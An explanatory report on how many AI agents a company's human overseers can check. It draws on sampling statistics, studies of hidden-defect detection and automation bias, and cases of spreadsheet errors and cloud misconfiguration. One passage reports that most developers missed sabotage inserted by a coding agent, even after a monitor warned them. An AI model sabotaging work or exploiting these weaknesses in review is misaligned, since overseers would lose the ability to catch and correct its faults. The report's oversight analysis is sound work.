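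Experiments suggest that the formula is too optimistic. In Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out*, people directed simulated robots in a search task, and adding more than about eight robots brought diminishing returns, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (Becker, Ertel and McLurkin, 2014). *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) found that one reason is the time vehicles lose while waiting for an operator to notice that they need help. This reduced the number that one person could manage by 36% compared with a model that ignored waiting, even in a highly automated system where operators had to step in only for exceptions. A loss of that size would reduce Larkfield's 10 agents per overseer to about six.

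The plateau depends on the task, so eight is not a general human limit. In an online game that Becker and colleagues built, players used up to 500 simple robots to push an object through a maze, and did best with about 130. Taranta and colleagues report that one person directed 174 air and ground vehicles in a military field exercise. In both cases, a single command moved many machines at once. These figures are a poor guide to reviewing agents' work, because an overseer who checks one agent's payment learns nothing about another agent's letter.

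The closest evidence on AI agents comes from programmers. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 Microsoft developers who regularly ran several coding agents at once, eight of whom usually ran three. They then built a tool with a planning screen and a dashboard showing which agents needed attention, and tested it on 16 people. With the tool, the peak number of agents each participant ran at once rose from an average of 2.31 to 3.25, and participants finished 63% more tasks per minute. They did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents.

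The participants also didn't have to review the code, so the experiment measured how many agents people could keep busy, which may be more than they could check. Long and colleagues cite figures suggesting that agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. At those speeds, someone who read every line could not keep up with even one agent writing continuously.

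Fan-out has another weakness when the machines are office agents, because measuring neglect time requires somebody who can tell when performance has dropped. An operator can see that a robot is stuck against a wall, but an agent that tells colleagues each other's salaries seems to be working normally. Its neglect time may look very long only because nobody has noticed the fault.

### Checking a sample

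Overseers can estimate how often agents go wrong by checking a random sample of their actions. If they check 300 actions and find no faults, they can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 1%. If the true rate were 1%, each check would have a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong, so the chance of 300 clean checks would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%.

Adding agents doesn't increase the time needed to check a sample of a given size. At 6 minutes each, 300 checks take 30 hours, whether the sample comes from 10,000 actions or 40,000. This largely removes the problem of scale when the agents are identical. To count as identical, they must have the same model, instructions, tools and permissions, because an agent that is harmless in one department's folder may expose private data in another's.

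If different people built the agents in different ways, a sample of 300 from all of Larkfield's actions would still show that the average fault rate is probably below 1%, but not that each agent's rate is. If the company's 500 agents are equally active, five of them could get every action wrong without pushing the average above 1%. To give the same assurance about each agent, the overseers would need 500 separate samples, which would take 15,000 hours, or 75 weeks of the whole team's time.

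| Larkfield's 500 agents in January | Samples needed | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1 | 30 |
| Built from 20 shared templates, with no other differences | 20 | 600 |
| All built differently | 500 | 15,000 |

This is why the number of deployers matters as well as the number of agents. One deployer who runs 100 copies of an agent adds little to the sampling work, whereas 100 deployers who each write their own instructions may add 3,000 hours. The average agent at Larkfield also needs 15 weeks to take 300 consequential actions, and its owner may well change it before then, so the overseers would never collect a full sample for many custom-built agents.

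Sampling also can't reliably prevent a rare disaster. If one action in 10,000 would cause a catastrophic loss, Larkfield's agents take one about once a week in January, and a random sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including it. Even if it does, the overseer may see the action only after the money has gone. Sampling is therefore suitable for actions whose faults are minor or reversible. In January, Larkfield's overseers could check every high-risk action before it takes effect and have 100 hours left, enough for three samples of 300 a week. By the following January, checking the high-risk actions alone would take 400 hours, and the overseers have 260.

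A fault rate below 1% can also become less reassuring as the fleet grows. It could still mean almost 100 faulty actions a week when the agents take 10,000, and almost 400 when they take 40,000.

### How often a check finds the fault

The calculations so far assume that an overseer who checks a faulty action notices the fault. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 36 people who could program in Python. Each used a coding agent on six short tasks, and in two of them the agent wrote code with a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code.

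Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. An overseer's confidence is therefore poor evidence that a check worked.

They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the difference must be time spent fixing the defect after finding it, so the result doesn't prove that slower checking finds more. But it does cast doubt on Larkfield's figure of 6 minutes per check. If an effective check takes 10.8 minutes, coverage in January is 11% instead of 20%.

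A low detection rate also weakens the sampling result. If overseers notice only 39% of the faults they look at, 300 clean checks show only that the fault rate is below about 2.5%, and they would need about 760 clean checks to show that it is below 1%. At that detection rate, Larkfield would have found eight faulty actions a week in January instead of 20. Insurance work differs from programming, so the company would have to measure its own detection rate, but it has no good reason to assume 100%.

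Beginners resolved 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents was not associated with better results. This suggests that a company should choose overseers who know the work, even if they have used agents less.

Participants also did better after seeing how their first three solutions had turned out. They resolved 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, though practice may explain part of the improvement. Alertness seemed to fade quickly. Participants caught half of the hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a faultless task came in between. Eleven defects is a very small sample, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

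### Fatigue, habit and loss of skill

Dissanayake and colleagues studied people for a single session, but overseers do this work every week. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* reviews research on longer periods and concludes that overseeing automated systems gradually weakens the abilities it requires.

One cause is approval fatigue, the paper's term for the habit of approving requests by reflex. Another is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. People are also more likely to agree with an answer if they see it before forming their own view.

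Experienced people develop shortcuts too. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who oversee coding agents. Some treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, or assumed code was correct because it had passed its tests. These shortcuts save time and often work, but they fail on hidden defects like those Dissanayake and colleagues planted. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same technology company and mostly gave agents small tasks, so the interviews don't show how common these habits are elsewhere.

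Automated screening can direct an overseer's attention to the right action, but the overseer still has to take the warning seriously. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even when a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code.

Better agents can make human checking less effective. Naito cites evidence that inspectors miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. Suppose the fault rate falls from 2% to 1% while the share that overseers catch falls from 60% to 20%. Overseers would still miss eight faults in every 1,000 actions they check, even though the agents make half as many faults.

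Loss of skill is slower and harder to measure. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators who rarely do a job themselves lose the ability to do it, yet have to take over when the machine fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites recent research that suggests the same, including an observational study of endoscopists who had worked with AI and early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The endoscopy study is more relevant to oversight because endoscopists have to spot abnormalities. Neither study measured people who oversee office agents, so how quickly Larkfield's overseers might lose skill is unknown.

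One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. The paper replies that a search engine returns a page to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act, often partway through a multi-step plan. It also argues that agents are changing faster than people can learn their weaknesses. This second argument is stronger for a company that changes its agents every few months than for one that runs the same agent for years. People can improve, as the second round of the programming experiment suggests, but those participants had just received their results. Overseers who never find out which faults they missed have much less to learn from.

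The paper recommends the usual protections of breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI, but these take time away from review. If each of Larkfield's 10 overseers spends two of their 20 protected hours practising claims work unaided, capacity falls from 200 hours to 180, and coverage from 20% to 18%. This may be worthwhile if it keeps the detection rate up, because review achieves little if the overseer no longer recognises a bad decision.

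Naito suggests setting capacity from an institution's own records. For each type of task, the institution compares reviewers' daily workload with the errors they miss, and keeps the workload below the level at which they start to miss more. Larkfield might find that its overseers can work carefully for three hours a day but not for four. Its 10 overseers would then have 150 hours of review capacity a week instead of 200.

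## Spreadsheet errors: many authors, few checkers

A spreadsheet formula is a small program. When personal computers reached offices in the 1980s, long before AI agents, millions of people began to write these programs. Most had no training in how to test them, and few of their colleagues could check their work. Researchers have since measured how often spreadsheets are wrong and how many errors an inspector finds.

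### How many people write programs at work

Scaffidi, Shaw and Myers (2005), in *The "55M End-User Programmers" Estimate Revisited*, used US labour statistics to project how many Americans would program at work in 2012. They expected 90 million people to use computers at work, of whom more than 55 million would use spreadsheets or databases and more than 13 million would describe themselves as programmers. Official projections were for fewer than 3 million professional programmers. That gives at least 18 spreadsheet or database users, and at least four self-described programmers, for each professional.

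The 55 million is an upper limit, because some of these people only type numbers into spreadsheets that others built. Neither figure is an oversight ratio, since most professional programmers had no duty to check their colleagues' spreadsheets.

The two groups also have different aims. *End User Software Engineering* describes professionals as people paid to ship and maintain software, while end users write programs to support some other job. An accountant who has finished a budget may see no reason to spend another day testing the formulas.

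### How often spreadsheets are wrong

Panko's *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) brings together 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone. On average, 3.9% of cells contained an error. Large inspections of professional software found errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines, so office workers don't seem much more careless than programmers.

A low error rate per cell can still make the final figure unreliable, because that figure may depend on many cells. If each of *n* cells has a chance *e* of being wrong:

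chance of a wrong result = 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

With an error rate of 1% per cell, the chance that 100 cells are all correct is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A result that depends on all 100 cells is therefore wrong about 63% of the time.

| Errors per cell | Result rests on 25 cells | Result rests on 100 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Wrong 2% of the time | Wrong 10% of the time |
| 1% | 22% | 63% |
| 3.9% | 63% | 98% |

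The formula assumes that errors are independent and that every error changes the result. But people copy formulas, so one mistake often appears in many cells. *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) reports an audit of 50 spreadsheets that organisations were using, in which the average mistake affected ten cells. Because wrong cells cluster, fewer results are wrong than the table suggests.

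Audits of working spreadsheets usually find errors, but the figures depend heavily on the method. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) lists audits that together found errors in 24% of 367 spreadsheets. Most of the 367 came from a British tax audit that counted only errors large enough to increase the tax due. The audits from 1997 onwards, which generally used better methods, found errors in 91% of 54 spreadsheets.

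A later version of Panko's summary reported errors in 94% of 88 spreadsheets and in 5.2% of cells. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, argue that neither number is reliable. Three of the seven sources were unpublished, and most gave little or no information about what counted as an error. The biggest problem was a set of 30 financial models. Auditors had raised questions about 6.9% of the formulas in the first drafts, and the summary counted these questions as errors in finished spreadsheets, even though the developers went on to revise the models six times on average.

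This criticism affects the average cell error rate much more than the share of spreadsheets with errors. Without the 30 models, the first falls from 5.2% to about 1.3%, but the second falls only from 94% to 91%. The audit of 50 spreadsheets gave similar results, with errors in 47 of them and in 1.8% of formula cells. Over a third of those errors were numbers typed directly into formulas, which may do no harm until somebody needs to change the number. The audit's cell error rate was between 0.8% and 1.8%, depending on the definition of an error.

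Many real errors also turn out not to matter. For *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2008), Powell, Lawson and Baker audited 25 spreadsheets from five organisations and discussed every suspected error with the person who had built the spreadsheet. Only 117 of the 381 suspected errors were real, and 47 of those had no effect on the numbers. Of the 66 others whose effect the researchers could express as a percentage, 47 changed the affected figure by less than 10%, but four changed it by more than 100%. The largest error in the study came to over $100 million.

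If 40% of errors are harmless, as in that study, the 63% in the table falls to 45%. The developers volunteered their spreadsheets, so the sample may be better than average. Even so, the study suggests that an inspector's main task is to find a few serious errors among many trivial ones.

### What inspectors catch

Panko reports that, across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, people inspecting a spreadsheet found 60% of the errors on average. Researchers usually plant the errors in such experiments, and planted errors may not resemble real ones. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) instead used spreadsheets in which students had made their own mistakes. Other students found 54 of the 97 errors, or 56%. They caught 69% of slips, such as a mistyped entry, but only 48% of errors where the author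 had chosen the wrong calculation.

Extra inspectors help least with the spreadsheet errors that are hardest to see. Aurigemma and Panko cite an experiment by Anderson with 65 people who had almost seven years of spreadsheet experience on average. When a formula covered the wrong range of cells, 57% of them noticed, but only 6% noticed a faulty lookup formula. If three such people inspected the same spreadsheet independently, the chance that at least one would notice the error would be 92% for the wrong range but only 17% for the faulty lookup.

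Groups find more spreadsheet errors than individuals. In an experiment by Panko and Halverson, groups found about two-thirds of the errors and individuals about one-third. In another of Panko's experiments, groups mostly pooled the errors that their members had found alone. An organisation might therefore get most of the benefit by having people inspect separately and then combine their lists, without a long meeting.

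Studies of checking software conflict. Aurigemma and Panko had five students run two tools on the spreadsheets with 97 known errors, which gave 970 chances for a tool to flag an error. The students judged only five of the resulting flags useful. In the audit of 50 working spreadsheets, software led the auditors to about four-fifths of the errors they found.

The gap may be partly due to the auditors' use of a mapping tool, which shows where a formula breaks the pattern of its neighbours. Aurigemma and Panko did not test that feature. The auditors also had no access to the developers and averaged only 3.25 hours on each spreadsheet, so they may have missed many errors that leave no visible trace. If so, four-fifths of the errors they found could be a much smaller share of all the errors. They also lost some of that time to false warnings, since about 90% of the warnings from one tool's tests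 pointed to cells without an error. Those tests missed 64% of the cells that had one.

### Why organisations rarely paid for inspection

According to Aurigemma and Panko, a commercial inspection takes a team of three to five people about 50 hours each. The 3.25-hour audits took much less labor, and students and recent graduates could do them after about ten hours of training, but nobody expected the audits to find every error.

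Even short audits take a lot of labour when there are many spreadsheets. Panko cites a count of 65,806 spreadsheets on the departmental servers of two organisations. At 3.25 hours each, auditing them all once would take about 130 working years of 1,600 hours. Having three people fully inspect each one would take about 6,200 working years.

Larkfield would have a smaller version of this problem. If auditing an agent also took 3.25 hours, its 10 overseers would need eight weeks, doing nothing else, to audit the 500 agents it has in January. A year later, 13 overseers would need 25 weeks for 2,000 agents. An agent may take more or less time to audit than a spreadsheet, so Larkfield would have to time some audits of its own.

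Cost can't be the whole explanation, because software companies test their code despite similar costs. Aurigemma and Panko report that these companies spend 30% to 40% of their development effort on testing and inspection, which reduces the share of lines with errors from 2–5% to 0.1–0.2%. In the 1960s, many programmers thought spending so much on testing was unjustified. They changed their minds partly because faulty programs often crash. A faulty spreadsheet usually shows a wrong number instead, and its author may never notice.

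People also overestimate their own accuracy. In an experiment by Panko and Featherman, 86% of participants made an error in their spreadsheet, but the median participant estimated a 10% chance of having made one. Many people check a spreadsheet by looking over the results to see if they seem reasonable. Panko argues that this habit encourages overconfidence, because people who find a few errors think they are good at finding them, and people who find none conclude that the spreadsheet is correct.

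Other authors know about a problem and leave it. Some developers told Powell and colleagues in interviews that they had known a formula "wasn't quite right" but had accepted it because the answer was correct or close enough. When asked what kept them from building better spreadsheets, the developers most often mentioned time pressure.

### JPMorgan's risk model

In 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. The office had recently adopted a new model of value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio might lose over a short period. The bank's own task force reported on the losses in January 2013.

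According to passages quoted in the New Statesman (2013), staff ran the model by copying and pasting data from one spreadsheet to another. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates when it should have used their average. If a rate rises from 1.0% to 1.1%, dividing the 0.1-point change by the average of 1.05 gives a rise of 9.5%, while dividing by the sum of 2.1 gives 4.8%. The mistake probably halved the volatility in the model, which made the portfolio look safer than it was.

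The bank did have model reviewers, and they called the spreadsheet process "error prone", according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives. A risk committee approved the model, but the bank never automated the calculations. Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* reports that one specialist in London worked on the model, and that the trader he or she reported to sent an e-mail urging more pressure on the validation staff. CFO adds that some risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the office, and that its new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders built up their positions. Adding reviewers without giving them more authority might have made little difference.

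The loss had other causes besides the formula. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) describes traders who hid losses for months and a bank that routinely disregarded breaches of its risk limits. The report recommends investigating any new model that substantially lowers the measured risk. That rule would have flagged this model without anyone having to inspect every spreadsheet in the bank.

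JPMorgan's board approved changes of its own, according to JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a notice to investors. They include clearer reports to the board's risk committee on whether staffing and technology are adequate, and a clearer statement of how capable and independent the board expects risk staff to be. The notice gives no staffing numbers, so it isn't possible to calculate how many models each reviewer had to cover.

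### England's missing COVID-19 cases

In October 2020, Public Health England announced that 15,841 positive COVID-19 tests from the previous eight days were missing from its daily figures. The agency had been combining laboratories' results in spreadsheet files, and some of the files had reached the maximum size. The BBC reported that the agency was using an old Excel format that holds about 65,000 rows, and that each test took up several rows. Results that did not fit never reached the next system. The people tested had received their results, but contact tracers were late in reaching anyone those people might have infected.

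Comparing the number of results laboratories sent with the number that arrived would have revealed this fault. An inspector could have checked every formula without finding it, because it was not in the formulas. A computer can compare the two counts every day, however many files there are, so the agency needed a better check more than it needed extra inspectors.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

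In 2012, the UK Department for Transport cancelled a rail franchise after finding serious mistakes in how it had run the competition. This led the government to review its own models, and the Treasury published the review, led by Nicholas Macpherson, in March 2013. The review identified more than 500 models critical to the work of government and recommended that departments keep a list of such models, give each one a named senior owner, and check riskier models more. There seems to be no published comparison of error rates in these models before and after the review.

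Checking only the important spreadsheets reduces the work, but perhaps not by enough. In one organisation that Panko (2000) describes, 46% of 402 non-trivial spreadsheets were important or very important to the business, so almost half would still need checking.

The organisation also has to do the sorting deliberately, because authors don't necessarily take more care when more is at stake. Powell and colleagues found that one of the best spreadsheets they audited was for scheduling nurses and doctors at a medical practice, where a mistake would have done little harm. Some of the worst were for calculating a financial firm's tax liabilities, which ran into billions.

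According to Powell and colleagues, auditors at the British tax agency could stop checking a spreadsheet early if a significant error seemed unlikely, if an error would have little effect, or if a full audit would take too many resources. The first two rules direct effort to where it is most useful. The third is riskier because complexity, which Powell and colleagues found to be a major source of errors, may also make a spreadsheet take more resources to audit.

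Some controls prevent errors without adding any checkers. Cell protection locks formulas so that users can't accidentally type numbers over them. Panko cites a survey of a mining company in which about 30% of spreadsheets had this error, yet other surveys found cell protection in no more than half of spreadsheets.

Advice on design has weaker support. In one experiment that Powell and colleagues review, students without guidance made 6.4 errors on average, while those given one of three short guides averaged between 4.2 and 4.6. In another, a structured design method reduced errors in links between worksheets from 10% to 7%, but a follow-up found no effect on other kinds of error. Panko found almost no difference in error rates between spreadsheets that kept their input numbers in a separate section and ones that did not.

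The best results in the 25-spreadsheet study came from a small consulting company, where the researchers found no errors in the five spreadsheets they audited. They credit the company's highly educated staff and a culture that demands excellence. With only five spreadsheets from one firm, it is hard to know which of these mattered, or whether another company could copy them.

No study isolates the effect of the ratio itself. That would require comparing similar organisations with different numbers of checkers per author, and counting errors the same way in each. Powell and colleagues recommend a similar approach, studying an organisation before and after it introduces new checking procedures, but their review found no such study.

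The closest evidence comes from experiments that varied how many people built each spreadsheet. In a study by Panko and Halverson, students working alone made errors in 4.6% of cells, and 86% of their spreadsheets had at least one error. Groups of three made errors in 1.0% of cells, and 27% of their spreadsheets had at least one. An earlier experiment found a smaller improvement, from 5.6% of cells for individuals to 3.8% for pairs and 1.9% for groups of four. The group members worked together from the start, so a separate checker who sees only the finished spreadsheet might find fewer of the errors.

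## Cloud misconfiguration: many account holders, few security staff

A team that needed a server in the 1990s usually had to ask the IT department, which bought the machine, connected it and decided who could reach it. Cloud services removed that step. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), anyone with an account can create a server or a storage area in minutes, and the same person chooses its security settings. *There's a Hole in that Bucket!* (Continella, Polino and colleagues, 2018) says that even people without technical skills can use cloud storage, but that access becomes very hard to manage as the amount of storage grows.

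A cloud provider and its customer divide the work of keeping data safe. Doppler (2025), a security vendor, writes that Amazon had to secure the physical infrastructure and its core services, while its customer, the bank Capital One, had to configure its own firewalls, applications and access rights. A customer's mistake can expose data even if the provider makes none.

A misconfiguration is a setting that leaves a system less secure than it should be. The standard example is an Amazon storage area, called a bucket, that anyone on the internet can read. *Insecure AWS S3 buckets* (2018), a warning from the Australian security organisation AUSCERT, describes buckets that let any visitor list and read the files inside. In 2017 the marketing company Alteryx left open a bucket containing data on more than 120 million US households, according to Trend Micro's *Data on 123 Million US Households Exposed*.

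Some settings are easy to misread. Censys' *It's Raining Buckets* explains that Amazon's "Authenticated User" group includes everyone with an AWS account, which anyone can open for free. The name sounds like it means a company's own staff.

### Scans for open buckets

In an early scan, the security company Rapid7 checked 12,328 buckets and found that 1,951, or 16%, were public, according to ITPro's *AWS S3 problems*. About 60% of the exposed files were images, many of which probably belonged on public websites. Other files contained database passwords or personal data.

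Nobody outside Amazon has a list of all buckets, so researchers must find or guess their names and then test whether each bucket is open. *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild* (2023) explains that Continella and colleagues got some names from records of the web addresses that computers had looked up. In *Stratosphere* (2023), Cable, Gregory and colleagues trained a system on leaked bucket names, much as password crackers learn how people choose passwords. Both teams found thousands of public buckets with sensitive data, including private keys and national defence documents.

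*Stratosphere* found 2.7 times as many public buckets as earlier techniques, and 5.8 times as many that let outsiders change and delete files. Buckets with harder-to-guess names were therefore more likely to have this serious fault, so a scan of easy names understates how common it is.

### Misconfiguration as a share of breaches

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* places about 8% of more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in its category for people's mistakes. Misconfiguration is one of the three most common mistakes, along with sending data to the wrong person and losing it, so it must account for less than 8% of breaches. The 2024 edition allows a closer estimate. Its chapter *Miscellaneous Errors* attributes about 10% of breaches to misconfiguration, apparently counting only those due to mistakes. Mistakes caused 25% of all breaches that year, so misconfiguration would have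 caused about 2.5%.

The share of breaches due to mistakes fell from 25% in Verizon's 2024 report to 12% in 2025 and 8% in 2026, but this doesn't prove that people became more careful. Verizon gets its cases from partner organisations, and it attributed part of a jump in mistakes in the 2024 edition to partners sharing more data. The share also falls when other kinds of breach, such as ransomware attacks, become more common.

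These percentages probably understate the problem. Every breach in the category began with an insider's mistake and had no outside attacker, so a theft through a badly configured firewall would presumably count as something else. Verizon also counts an incident as a breach only if someone outside is confirmed to have seen the data. Security researchers discover most open data stores, and nobody knows how often other people have copied the contents first.

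### Capital One

Capital One was unusually committed to the cloud. It had eight data centres in 2014 and planned to have none by the end of 2020, according to Fortune (2019). In March 2019, an outsider copied the personal details of about 100 million people who had applied for its credit cards.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) describes how Paige Thompson, a former Amazon employee, scanned AWS customers' servers for misconfigured firewalls that let outside commands through. Thompson used such commands to obtain credentials for accounts that could read stored data, listed the buckets those accounts could open, and copied the contents. More than 30 organisations lost data. A jury convicted Thompson of wire fraud and unauthorised access in 2022.

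Thompson copied the bank's data on 22 March. The bank learned of the theft on 17 July, almost four months later, from an emailed tip that its data was on a public website (Krebs on Security, 2019).

Capital One's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), found in its *Consent Order* (2020) that the bank had not assessed the risks effectively before it began moving to the cloud in about 2015, and had not dealt effectively with security alerts. It also found that internal auditors had missed numerous weaknesses and had not reported clearly on others. When they did raise concerns, the board did not always hold managers to account. Capital One neither admitted nor denied the findings, and paid an $80 million penalty under a separate OCC order.

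The bank may also have been short of security staff. Computing's *Capital One management was alerted by staff of multiple security issues* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that many members of the security team blamed understaffing for the neglect of routine measures. The same team had to make sure firewalls were properly configured, according to GigaLaw's *Capital One Employees Raised Concerns Before Data Breach*. A third of its employees left in 2018, according to Benzinga's *Capital One Cyberbreach A Result Of High Turnover*. All three articles rely on the Journal's unnamed sources, and the OCC's findings don't mention staff numbers. There seems to be no public figure for how many people at the bank could create cloud servers and storage, so its oversight ratio is unknown.

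More auditors might have found more of the weaknesses, but they couldn't have made the board act on the ones it already knew about. The OCC's order reflects this, since it required the board to scrutinise how managers responded to audit findings and did not set a staffing ratio. It also required the bank to list its cloud controls and test them against that list, check that its inventory of equipment and software was complete, look for gaps in audit coverage, and assess the expertise of its audit staff. The OCC lifted the order in August 2022, according to American Banker's *Capital One released from consent order related to 2019 data breach*.

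### Microsoft Power Apps

Microsoft Power Apps lets people build business applications with little programming, much as Copilot Studio now lets them build agents. Power Apps users could also publish websites, called portals, that displayed lists of records. *By Design* (2021), a report by the security company UpGuard, explains how these lists became public by accident.

The records were in tables that blocked anonymous visitors by default. But a list did not apply its table's permissions unless the builder switched on "Enable Table Permissions", which was off by default. If the builder turned on a data feed for the list but left this setting off, anyone could download the records. The feeds were easy to find because their addresses followed a standard pattern.

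UpGuard found more than a thousand open lists on a few hundred portals. It notified 47 organisations that they had exposed personal information, and counted 38 million records in total. The records included vaccination appointments in Denton County, Texas, and more than 250,000 apparent Social Security numbers at the haulage company J.B. Hunt. Exposure doesn't always lead to theft. In Indiana, access logs showed that nobody except UpGuard had taken the data.

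Experts missed the problem as well as untrained builders. Several government bodies told UpGuard that they had reviewed the security of their applications without noticing it. Groups within Microsoft had made the same mistake, even though the company's documentation included an accurate warning, and one of their portals exposed the details of 332,000 people on the company's payroll. Extra reviewers would have made little difference unless they knew about this particular setting.

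UpGuard reported the problem to Microsoft on 24 June 2021. Microsoft closed the case five days later because the software was working "by design", so UpGuard spent the following weeks contacting the owners of exposed data itself. Getting New York's transit authority to close one portal took two weeks of emails and phone calls. Microsoft later released a tool for checking existing portals and switched on table permissions by default for new ones, which protected even builders who had never heard of the setting.

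### Automatic scanning and its backlogs

Software can check cloud settings more reliably than it can check spreadsheet formulas. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, points out that a program can read every setting through the provider's interface. A scanner compares the settings with a list of rules, such as "no bucket containing customer data may be public", and sends an alert when it finds a violation. It can run continuously, which is useful because staff often change settings while fixing something else.

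Someone still has to deal with the alerts. Capital One had developed Cloud Custodian, a rules engine for cloud accounts, and Security Magazine argues that the bank should have used it to alert someone to the problem. Given the OCC's finding about unhandled alerts, it is far from certain that another alert would have prevented the theft.

The best figures on backlogs come from related scans, which look for software flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Verizon's data included 68.7 million such findings in 2022 and 527.3 million in 2025, from a similar number of organisations. The share still open after 28 days fell from about 45% to 35%, but the number still open rose from 31 million to 184 million. In every year, 60% to 70% of the flaws were still open after a week. Verizon suggests that organisations may already be fixing flaws as fast as their current resources allow.

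Larkfield could reach the same limit. Suppose it installs a scanner that produces one alert per agent per week, and an overseer needs 12 minutes to handle each one.

| | January | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 500 | 2,000 |
| Alerts a week | 500 | 2,000 |
| Hours needed to deal with them | 100 | 400 |
| Hours available for all review | 200 | 260 |
| Hours needed if Larkfield blocks the settings behind 80% of alerts | 20 | 80 |

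In January, the alerts take up half of the overseers' time. A year later, 700 alerts a week would go unanswered even if the overseers did no other work. If Larkfield could block the most common unsafe settings, the overseers would have 180 hours a week left to review what the agents do. In practice they would have less, because some deployers would ask for exceptions and somebody would have to consider each request.

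### Blocking rules and safer defaults

A blocking rule rejects an unsafe setting before it takes effect, so no one has to fix it later. A safe default protects people who never look at the settings, but account holders can still change it.

Before Amazon tightened its defaults in April 2023, its representative Massingham told the magazine Verdict Encrypt that the company had no switch that would remove the problem of open buckets, because customers sometimes have good reasons to make them public. New buckets were already private, but an owner could open one with a single mistaken rule. Amazon now also turns on a block that overrides such rules, and the owner has to remove it before the bucket can become public. Owners can still publish images for a website, but they are much less likely to publish customer records by accident.

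No published scan seems to compare buckets created before and after this change. Verizon's 2024 report described a three-year decline in misconfiguration, but that decline started before Amazon changed the default, so it doesn't show whether the change helped. Older buckets kept their existing settings, so any effect on the total number of open buckets would have been gradual.

A default also protects only the platform that adopts it. ReliaQuest, a security company, searched several kinds of storage and file-sharing services for exposed files and found only 7% of them in Amazon buckets, so even a perfect fix by Amazon would have left the rest exposed.

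Microsoft later renamed Power Apps portals Power Pages. Costello (2024), in *Microsoft Power Pages*, described organisations that were still exposing sensitive data, this time because they had given anonymous visitors too many permissions, or had given the permissions to logged-in visitors but let anyone register. One company that worked for Britain's National Health Service exposed more than 1.1 million records, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Power Pages Misconfiguration Leads to Data Exposure*. The new default dealt with a setting that builders had overlooked, but it couldn't stop them from granting access too widely. Neither source gives the share of all portals that exposed data, so it isn't clear whether the problem became less common.

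Permissions are harder to automate because the right answer depends on what each person or program needs to do. Verizon measured how quickly companies' suppliers fixed faults in their cloud accounts. Half of the problems involving multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) were fixed in about a month, while half of those involving weak passwords and excessive permissions took almost eight months. Verizon points out that almost every account should have multifactor authentication, whereas deciding exactly which permissions every account needs is nearly impossible in the time available. The comparison is limited because the slower group was much smaller (354 cases against 7,513) and includes weak passwords, which are easy to define. Suppliers were also slightly less likely to fix all of their authentication problems (23%) than all of the others (31%).

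The theft at Capital One shows why permissions are hard to set. Many programs need to read stored data, so a general ban would stop them from working. Someone would have to notice that a firewall's account has no reason to read credit card applications, and block that access before an attacker used it.

Larkfield faces the same limit with its agents. If someone had labelled the salary files correctly, it could block every agent from opening them, and the rule would work as well for 2,000 agents as for 500. But it couldn't write a similar rule against wrongly refusing a claim, because an agent uses the same permissions to refuse a valid claim as an invalid one. To find the mistake, a person or an AI auditor capable of judging the decision has to compare the claim with the policy.

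## Software: security specialists, code reviewers and coding agents

Companies that write software check it in two main ways. Security specialists set rules, run tests and examine risky designs, while developers read one another's code before it goes live. Surveys since 2009 have compared the numbers of specialists and developers. More recently, public records have shown how often people review the code that agents write.

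### Security specialists per developer

The longest series of figures comes from the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), a survey that began in 2008 with nine large companies. Its researchers interview staff about how their company secures its software. They count the specialists in the software security group and the "champions", who are developers, testers and others who take an interest in security and help with it. Earlier editions called the champions the "satellite".

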